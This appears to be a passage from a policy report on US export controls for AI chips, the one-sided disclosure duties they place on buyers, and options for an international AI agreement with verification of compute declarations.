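Laws on large training runs bind the companies that train AI models, but American export rules for AI chips, the processors that train and run those models, again put most of the disclosure duties on buyers. A foreign company that wants the most advanced chips may have to tell the US government what it will do with them, where it will keep them and who its customers are. The United States publishes no comparable account of the chips on its own territory.

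The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses these exports. It has restricted advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power that companies based in China can use to build leading AI models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The rules in force in December 2026

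In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The rule, whose official title is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the unreleased weights of certain advanced models. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the country quotas would cover mainstream products as well as the most advanced ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

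The table separates current law from proposals, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rescinded; BIS never enforced it | Chips worldwide and some model weights |
| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | In force | Nvidia's H200 chip and similar or weaker ones |
| Rule on the United Arab Emirates, July 2026 | In force | Licence-free chips for approved companies |
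| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force since 19 November; comments close on 19 January 2027 | Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and chips for five more countries |
| Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act and Match Act | Bills before Congress | Tracking of exported chips; a ban on selling China newer chips; chipmaking equipment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill before Congress | Explicit power for BIS to restrict remote access |

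The first three bills are close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

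### A sale of H200 chips to China

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a Shanghai cloud company that rents out computing power. Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused the export license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption of denial with case-by-case review for suppliers that file a detailed certification.

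The supplier has to show that the chip is weak enough. BIS measures this by *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The limit is 21,000, so the H200 qualifies but Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not. A second limit applies to how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory.

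The supplier then tells BIS how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States. Its exports to China may not exceed half that amount, measured in TPP. It must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

Most of the remaining information concerns the buyer:

- The supplier confirms that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon use, and that no barred party will use them, even over the internet.
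- It obtains the Shanghai company's procedures for checking its own customers and passes them to BIS.
- It lists the customers who will rent the chips remotely, if they are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places or belong to a company that is.
- It describes the physical security of the buyer's site.
- It verifies that the buyer, as a cloud provider, will not pass model weights trained on the chips to any user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

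Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. BIS then checks the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule sets no schedule of visits to the buyer's data centre, so the laboratory test is the only independent check it guarantees, and that test does not cover how the buyer uses the chips. BIS learns about the buyer mostly through the seller, who makes money if the application succeeds.

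BIS estimates that its general application form takes about half an hour to submit. That estimate cannot include the work of finding out who rents computing power from a company in Shanghai. Anyone who drafts a duty like this should count the work of collecting the information as well as filing it.

Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, Eastland reported, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October. The disclosure duty is only one possible reason. The licence also limits quantities and puts American orders first, and either government's policy could have discouraged the trade.

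### What the supplying state discloses

The only figure about American stock in the H200 application is the number of H200s shipped to customers in the United States. The supplier gives this figure to BIS, and the rule does not provide for publishing it or showing it to the buyer. The US government could therefore learn where 10,000 H200s are in Shanghai, who guards them and who rents them, without telling China's government anything about chips in Texas.

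The reports on computing clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, would have given the US government more information about American holdings, but foreign governments would not have received them.

The condition on model weights is just as uneven. A Chinese cloud company that trains a model on licensed H200s must get permission before it passes the weights to a new recipient. An American company that trains the same model on the same chip can hand over the weights without telling BIS, at least since the control in the Diffusion Rule ended. Taken literally, the condition would also prevent the Chinese company from publishing its weights, because the company could not name everyone who might download them.

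### Renting the chips instead

A company can use a chip without owning it. It can send its data to someone else's data centre, train a model there and download the weights. The chip never moves, so nothing new would appear in customs records.

Many Chinese companies appear to have done this. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever that entity is located (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). But it was unclear whether the wording covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

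The November rule therefore depends on who uses the computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre where companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes can use more than 12 million TPP in total. About 758 H200s would pass that threshold. The count covers all sites that operate as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the duty by spreading its chips over several buildings.

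At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If training used 40% of that, a data centre at the threshold would take about 13 months to reach the 10²⁵ operations that trigger notification under the EU's AI Act, but roughly four months to complete a run the size of DeepSeek V3's main training, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese company could therefore train a fairly strong model without the data centre's supplier needing a licence under this threshold. The old duty to report clusters inside the United States began at 10²⁰ operations a second, about 130 times higher.

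The rule also discourages data centres from withholding information. The supplier must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that does not answer these questions may lose its chips, whereas a state faces no penalty for leaving the production column of its UN Register return empty. This is probably the strongest incentive to report in any regime considered so far, and it works because the buyer has few other places to buy chips.

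The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. A recipient with an American parent is exempt as long as the supplier reports each month on the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Two data centres in Johor could therefore buy the same chips under different rules if only one has an American parent.

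The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H200s in Virginia without triggering it, whereas renting 800 in Malaysia would trigger it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large training runs by them. The November rule contains no such duty for data centres in the United States.

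Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers over such services. It now maintains that the 2023 wording always applied where Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that breached the requirement to report themselves, so some would be reporting business they had good reason to think was legal. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

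### Whether the disclosures are reliable

Buyers and others further down the supply chain can defeat a duty to name the end user by lying, and the seller's paperwork may still look complete. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final recipient. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case over Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network had relabelled chips with the name of a made-up company.

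In a larger case that is still open, US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for possible breaches of export controls. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the matter (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). China's foreign ministry has called related espionage allegations unfounded. The case will be more useful to drafters if it shows which declaration failed and whether anyone checked it.

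Nobody has a reliable total for diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range is too wide to show whether disclosure catches most diversion or very little. The number of prosecutions can't show this either, because it rises both when smuggling increases and when enforcement improves.

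Physical inspection should be easier for chips than for plutonium. Chips are separate objects, so an inspector can count them without measurement error. Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and secretly resold 1,000. An inspector who asks to see 30 of them, chosen at random from the supplier's serial numbers, will find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If the data centre has resold only 100 chips, the same visit has a 26% chance of detecting the resale. Inspectors would also need to test the chips electronically, since a smuggler can copy a label.

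Getting an inspector to the site in time is harder than sampling the chips. *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), from the Gulf business publication EnterpriseAM, reports that BIS keeps an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates who works with local authorities against illegal procurement. One officer could sample 30 chips in an afternoon but could not make frequent visits to every data centre in the region.

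The Chip Security Act would add checks that need fewer visits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, such as location checks or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objected that inspections at predictable times would let an operator move things before the inspectors arrived. This is a good objection, and it is why nuclear inspectors can sometimes arrive with two hours' notice.

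One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 4 thousandths of a second, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. The nearest part of China is over 1,500 km from Singapore, so the check can show that the chip is not in China, but it can't rule out that a Chinese company is renting it.

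The chip industry had called such tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. But at the end of November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits. Nvidia set this condition itself, and no law yet requires it. Both the bill and Nvidia's condition apply to chips abroad, so neither would show where chips inside the United States are.

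A buyer's government can also collect information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials can check one figure against the other. A server with eight H100s, a chip of the same class as the H200, draws about 10 kW, so a data centre that declares 800 such chips should use about 1 MW plus cooling. If the meter shows 5 MW, officials have a reason to ask what else is running. If Malaysia and the United States shared their data, they could also match Malaysian imports against American sellers' monthly reports.

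### Chips designed in one country and made in another

Arms registers treat the exporter as the producer, which is usually right for tanks but often wrong for AI chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of them. When an American company installs one of these Taiwanese-made chips in the United States, customs officers record an American import.

A customs register would miss computing power rented across borders and chips used in the country that makes them. In an example with invented numbers, Taiwanese factories make 90 chips to American designs. They send 60 to the United States and 30 to a Malaysian data centre, which rents all its computing power to a Chinese company. A Chinese factory makes another 80 chips for use in China.

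| | Imports in the register | Chips that its companies can use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 |
| Malaysia | 30 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 110 |

By the measure from the first section, the register would expose 100% of what the United States acquired and none of what Chinese companies could use, although the American companies designed 90 of the 170 chips. If factories in Arizona later took over the work from Taiwan, the exposed share for the United States would fall without any change in American computing power.

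The H200 rule would distort the count further. A laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, so the register would show an H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer as an American import and then as an American export. The two entries cancel out in the bookkeeping identity, but a reader who looked only at imports would overstate American acquisitions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoids some of these problems by ignoring where a shipment starts. Its rules can cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, and its rules for chip factories depend on who designed the chip. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set checks for the companies that make and package chips. The November rule tightened them, so a factory now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to anyone, anywhere,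 unless BIS recognises their designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Taiwan can qualify as authorised, but Israeli ones cannot.

This closes a route that resembles licensed arms production. Previously, a Chinese company could design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. Now the factory must find out about its customer and may have to apply for a licence. But if the same design goes to a factory in Shanghai that uses no controlled technology, American rules require no report.

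### Why stock accounting fails for weights

An exporter of model weights keeps its own copy, so exports are not subtracted from its stock in the accounts. The accounts also don't reveal theft, because stolen weights leave no gap like the one stolen plutonium leaves in a plant's material balance.

Suppose a company holds one trained model in January, neither receives nor sends any during the year, and still holds it in December:

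1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

The accounts would balance even if a thief had copied the weights in June or the company had secretly given a copy to a foreign partner. Comparing the company's returns with the recipient's could expose an undeclared export only if the recipient declared its copy.

Customs officers would be unlikely to notice a transfer of model weights. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in under seven minutes. The recipient can then copy the model for its subsidiaries without asking the sender. A register that counted only the original transfer would understate from the first day how many parties had the model.

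Even that transfer goes unregistered when a developer publishes its model's weights openly, because there is no particular buyer and no importing government files a return. Download figures can't replace those returns because they don't show how many people have the model. One person may download it ten times, and a university may download it once and share it with 1,000 people.

The Diffusion Rule avoided part of this problem by covering only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This limit was sensible because BIS could not license an export to everyone, but it meant that the rule burdened developers that kept their models closed and left out those that had already made their weights available to rivals by publishing them. Now that the control is gone, no American export rule controls the weights of leading models as an item in their own right, although the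 licence condition on H200 buyers still restricts some transfers.

A reporting duty on model weights would have to cover information other than the number of copies, such as who has authorised access, where the developer stores the files and when it releases them. Executive Order 14110 took a similar approach. Such reports can be correct, but nobody can show that they are complete, because making a secret copy leaves the original files in place.

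### Buyers' complaints and the supplier's reasons

The Greek delegate's fear in 1925 that producers would attach political conditions to their sales applies almost directly to AI chips.

The clearest case is G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave the United Arab Emirates "enhanced favorable treatment" and let G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. That status ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it or both companies become American. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export-control experts had never seen such a condition, and that the rule does not specify how a company could meet it.

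Meeting it could damage G42's business. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing power they can use while keeping political and legal control. American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain an American company's data wherever it is stored, so an American G42 could hardly make the same promise. A licence can be even less secure. Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, won approval for the same number of chips as G42, but the US government can revoke its licence for a particular user or product.

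Disclosure can also put buyers in physical danger. Attacks hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck another in Bahrain because it helped the American military. A detailed record of which site holds which chips would help such an attacker. Under the January rule, a description of the buyer's physical security goes to the US government, and the buyer cannot control who reads it there.

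The Emirates have some influence over their supplier. They have invested in leading American AI companies, and Microsoft owns shares in G42. Greece had nothing similar to bargain with in 1925. But only very wealthy buyers have this protection, and a small state that wants 2,000 chips for its universities will probably have to accept whatever conditions come with them.

American officials defend the rules as a way to deny computing power to a rival. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) similarly defends the November rule as a way to prevent the use of rented computing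 power to get round existing restrictions on shipments.

The UN Register is supposed to build trust between states, so leaving out the producers' arsenals partly defeats its purpose. A supplier deciding on an export licence only needs to know whether the sale is safe, and information about American data centres would not help with that. The supplier therefore has a sound reason to ask only the buyer for information. The buyer still has a reason to object, because its neighbours and rivals may use the same chips without having to report anything.

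### Whether the controls push China to make its own chips

If the Greek delegate's prediction holds for chips, buyers who dislike the conditions will start making their own chips. A former member of Congress argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this is already happening. He writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares this to the effect of a 1998 law he voted for, which put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

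The satellite case supports the general mechanism, because being "ITAR-free" (free of the American arms-export rules) was an obvious selling point only while those rules were in force. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They come from an opinion column against new controls, and they give the number of processors but not how powerful each one is. Demand for AI chips was growing anyway, and China's government had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before the 2022 controls.

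The effects of disclosure and scarcity are also hard to separate. From 2022 to 2025, Chinese companies mostly could not buy the best American chips on any terms, so their turn to Huawei shows little about whether they object to disclosure. The January 2026 rule came closer to a test, since it offered the H200 to buyers who would name their users and describe their security. Huawei's shipments rose during the next six months, but the rule also limited how many H200s China could buy, and buyers knew that US policy might change again.

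A researcher could get a better answer by comparing Chinese purchases of the H200 with those of a slightly weaker American chip that needs no such disclosure. If buyers consistently chose the weaker chip when both were available, disclosure would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to account for price and for any advice from Beijing to buy Chinese chips.

Avoiding disclosure through domestic production is also harder with chips than with the weapons the Greek delegate had in mind. The 1925 convention regulated finished weapons, not the machines Greece would need for a rifle factory. The United States and some of its allies already restrict the machines that make advanced chips, and the Match Act would widen those restrictions. If the restrictions work, a Chinese buyer that refuses to disclose may have to settle for fewer or weaker chips. Otherwise, China will make more chips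 in factories that file no reports with customs officers or BIS.

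## Bringing exempt producers in: options for an international AI agreement

The United States uses export licences to make buyers describe their chips, but buyers have no way to require the same of the United States. That would take an agreement that the large producers accept as binding on themselves. Researchers have drafted such agreements since 2023, mainly to control dangerous AI. Fairer disclosure would be a side effect, but any draft has to specify who declares computing power, who reads the declarations and who is exempt.

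### The draft agreement of 2025

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want governments to postpone AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until someone can build it safely, and they admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

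Their draft sets limits as well as reporting duties. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek V3's main run would have been banned. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance, with all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

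Each member would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and whether the owner bought or made them. Members would submit it to a new Coalition Technical Body within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. Smaller clusters would be exempt, partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

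The draft's wording binds all members alike, but the United States and China would control what happens to the returns. The technical body would have to give them everything it received, unfiltered, and the draft guarantees no other member the same access. They would also be the first members of the Executive Council, whose unanimous approval every short-notice inspection would need. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre, while Japan could object only to individual inspectors visiting a Japanese one. Denying the inspected state a vote would remove this inequality.

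The agreement would cover military and intelligence data centres. The technical body could rely more on automatic checks there and send fewer foreign visitors, but Scher and colleagues concede that different treatment might damage the agreement if states thought it unfair.

States that stayed out would declare nothing, but members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them. This would put strong pressure on states that buy their chips abroad, but much less on a state with its own chip industry. MIRI has argued that the agreement could work without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect violations elsewhere. That argument holds only if nearly all the large producers join the coalition.

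The register would also serve as a list of targets. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or attack facilities where people are trying to build superintelligence, and its commentary recommends gathering chips into fewer sites partly because those are easier to disable. Registration would reveal little about where the largest data centres are, since they are hard to hide, but much more about smaller sites and about how the chips inside any site are connected.

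Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign an international AI agreement. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and the commentary suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

### Starting with the two largest producers

An appendix to the draft presents a slower route as hypothetical. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about their chips and AI research. Once a year, they would then confidentially tell each other what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware those systems use, and the location and size of their data centres. They would also announce major training runs in advance, but would not have to share model weights or algorithms. Other countries could later use the same forms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the main steps.

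This reverses the order of the arms registers, in which states reported trade first and left production for later. It would also give each of the two governments something in return for its own figures. The draft cites one step the two countries have taken, their 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. That agreement covers how they use AI, not how much computing power they hold.

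### Six ways to check a declaration

Baker and colleagues studied how states could check compliance with AI rules they had already agreed on, but did not draft a treaty. They proposed six layers of verification, and thought that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain unsolved, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
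| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, which the declared work must match | Analysts need separate, trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
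| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie without giving themselves away |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages reveal undeclared work | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings |

If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a secret training run and the layers failed independently, all six together would have a 98% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.5⁶). The three that rely on people and intelligence, which states could introduce soonest, would have an 88% chance. But these three could fail together. A secret project that employs only a few loyal people may produce no whistleblowers and no inconsistent interviews, which would leave only intelligence, with its 50% chance.

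Intelligence also helps some states much more than others. The United States and China can watch each other's power stations from space, but a small country with 2,000 chips can't watch theirs. If an agreement relies heavily on national intelligence, the small country has to trust findings it can't check.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls a state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and one that checks it the Verifier. Some agreements, it notes, require every state to be both. Under a one-sided duty, the buyer is always the Prover. The report adds that which institutions pay for compliance can depend on what an agreement governs, such as training models or running them. Exempting weaker chips would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave much AI work outside it.

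### What a 1% error could hide

Exempting producers could leave most AI chips unreported. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million AI chips, of which producers hold 8 million and buyers 2 million. If only buyers file returns, the returns cover 20% of the chips, even if every return is accurate.

Now suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, training uses 40% of that, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One chip contributes

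10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP

so the run needs about 29,000 chips. Under buyer-only returns, the producers have enough unreported chips for 276 such runs at once. If the producers also file returns but leave out 1% of their chips, the missing 80,000 are enough for two.

Even careless reports from producers would therefore leave far less room for secret training than perfect reports from buyers. But an error of 1% would still be too large to rule out a single secret run, which would require producers to omit less than about 0.36% of their chips from their reports.

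This tolerance shrinks as training methods improve. The table changes only the assumption about training methods, using a figure cited by Scher and colleagues that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year.

| | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed | Runs that 80,000 chips could hide | Error that could hide one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 28,900 | 2 | 0.36% |
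| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 8 | 0.12% |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 24 | 0.04% |

Most of the error would come from chips that were never listed, not from miscounting. A government may not itself know about all of them. According to the draft agreement, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure exceeds the 80,000 in the example.

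Even a complete list would not show how the chips had been used. At the same rate of use, the producers' 8 million chips would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. If sensors could account for that total only to within 1%, the unexplained part would again be large enough for two runs. Material accounting at a large plutonium plant has the same problem.

A state would find it harder to hide a data center than to leave it off a form, though. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 29,000 similar chips would need around 20 MW before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. A state could try to escape notice by spreading the training run over 30 sites with fewer than 1,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with little loss of efficiency, because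 an inspection system that depended on it being inefficient could fail without warning.

### Five drafting options

A drafter who wants producers to disclose has at least five options, and can combine them.

| Option | What it reveals | Who can refuse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal declarations by producers | Every member's chips, however it got them | Any producer, by staying out | The largest holder does not join or omits some sites |
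| Entry into force only when named producers join | Nothing until the last of them ratifies, then everything the treaty requires | Each named producer, with effect for everyone | One reluctant state blocks the treaty |
| Exemption until a rival joins | The chips of members that are not exempt | The rival, whose absence excuses others too | Rivals wait for each other |
| Confidential reports to a trusted body | Full figures to the body, and only findings or totals to others | Any state that does not trust the body | Staff leak the figures, or some members get privileged access |
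| Technical proofs | Whether a particular claim is true | Owners who will not install the equipment | The equipment is flawed, or the chips are undeclared |

Equal declarations come closest to what Burton offered in 1925. They give two rival producers a reason to take part, since each learns what the other holds. A state far ahead of the others has less to gain, because its declaration would mostly show them how far behind they are. Other states can't use chip supply to persuade it either if it makes its own chips or controls the companies that design them.

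Making entry into force depend on ratification by named producers would repeat the condition Britain set for the 1925 convention. Only two of the nine states Britain named ratified it. The 2025 draft seems to leave the question open, since MIRI lists no article on entry into force.

A drafter could have the treaty start once its members hold a set share of the world's chips, instead of naming the states that must join first. Suppose that in the invented example producer A holds 5 million chips, producer B holds 3 million, and the buyers hold 2 million between them. A 75% threshold would require both A and B. At 70%, A and all the buyers would be enough, so B would lose its veto. But somebody has to know these shares before the treaty starts, and the treaty's own reports are supposed to supply them. The text could name an outside estimate to use, or require each state to give a provisional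 total when it signs.

An exemption until a rival joins would protect a state with a secretive neighbour, as the 1925 exemption did for Russia's neighbours. It works badly if both states claim it, because each then waits for the other to join. *Cryptographic commitments*, which Harack and colleagues recommend for a different purpose, could help. Each state would use a standard formula to turn its declaration and a long random number into a short string of characters, and give the other state only the string. When both states later revealed their declarations and random numbers, each could repeat the calculation to confirm that the other had not changed its figures. The random number would stop a rival from finding the declaration by trying every plausible total.

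This would prevent either state from changing its declaration after seeing the other's, but a state could still refuse to reveal its declaration once the other had revealed its own. A neutral body could reduce that risk by holding both declarations under seal and opening them together.

When reports are confidential, who gets to read them matters more than the promise of secrecy. The technical body in the 2025 draft would have to protect members' secrets, but it would also have to pass everything to Washington and Beijing, so the two largest AI powers would see a Japanese report that almost no one else could. Publishing only totals doesn't hide each producer's figures when there are few producers. If the body announced that producers A and B together had 8 million chips, A could subtract its own 5 million and learn that B had 3 million.

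### How mature the technical proofs are

A technical proof would let a state show that it had kept a rule without revealing the model, the data or the code. For a rule that no run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the Oxford design would work roughly as follows:

- The equipment in a company's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to the code and data of each job. The other state receives the commitments but not the code or data.
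- The company later sends the same material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build, inspect and guard.
- Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments. They then run the agreed test, in this case a count of the operations.
- The other state learns only whether the job passed.

In one version, the chips would produce the commitments using *confidential computing*, a set of security features that keeps data hidden while a chip processes it. Some leading AI chips already have these features. The other version would put new devices in the network between the chips, so it could also cover older chips.

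Neither version is yet reliable against a determined government. Harack and colleagues rated rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think developers could build and install external devices perhaps within months, although the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are unknown. Adding features to the chips would take several years, and those features would be hard to trust because an inspector cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

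Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could evade the chip-based and external checks until research advances considerably. The 2025 draft uses an older estimate that secure chip features would take two to five years, and reports no known significant progress in the year or more since. By August 2026, researchers had measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this is still far from having a system that a hostile state has tried to break.

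Even perfect proofs would show only that a declaration is correct, not that it is complete. A secret data centre would send no commitments, so states would still need sales records, satellites and informants to find it.

A treaty signed soon would therefore have to work without these proofs but allow for them later. The 2025 draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify, which puts the whole burden of immature technology on the owners. A milder text could start with human inspectors and let a state replace them with technical proofs once the equipment had passed tests that both sides designed.

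### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley (2026) argued in *Proving the Negative*, an August article for the national security website War on the Rocks, that progress in verification could leave less room for an agreement. Daley is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada. He considered a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China ban training runs above a set size unless the state declares them beforehand and lets the other side monitor them.

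His argument builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between assurance and exposure, but adds a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so the other side is less sure that the state is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

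Better analysis might let a rival work out sooner, from a series of simple compliance reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI, so a state has to consider what its data might reveal in future as well as now.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a great deal. Suppose a monitor may ask whether a training run exceeded any size the monitor chooses. Each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so 20 questions are enough to narrow a million possibilities to one. A system designed to reveal only whether a run stayed below a threshold would then reveal the run's size almost exactly.

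Daley's historical example is the failed attempt at a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

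The loop is easiest to break where a new check reveals little that the old ones did not, as with the missile sensor at Votkinsk. A protected channel for whistleblowers could also make cheating riskier without giving a foreign government more data about every lawful training run. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors would see less that is unrelated to their work.

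As one remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This would rule out arrangements like the 2025 draft's, in which two governments receive all the data, because no one could confirm what they did with their copies. He also wants joint tests with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement is near.

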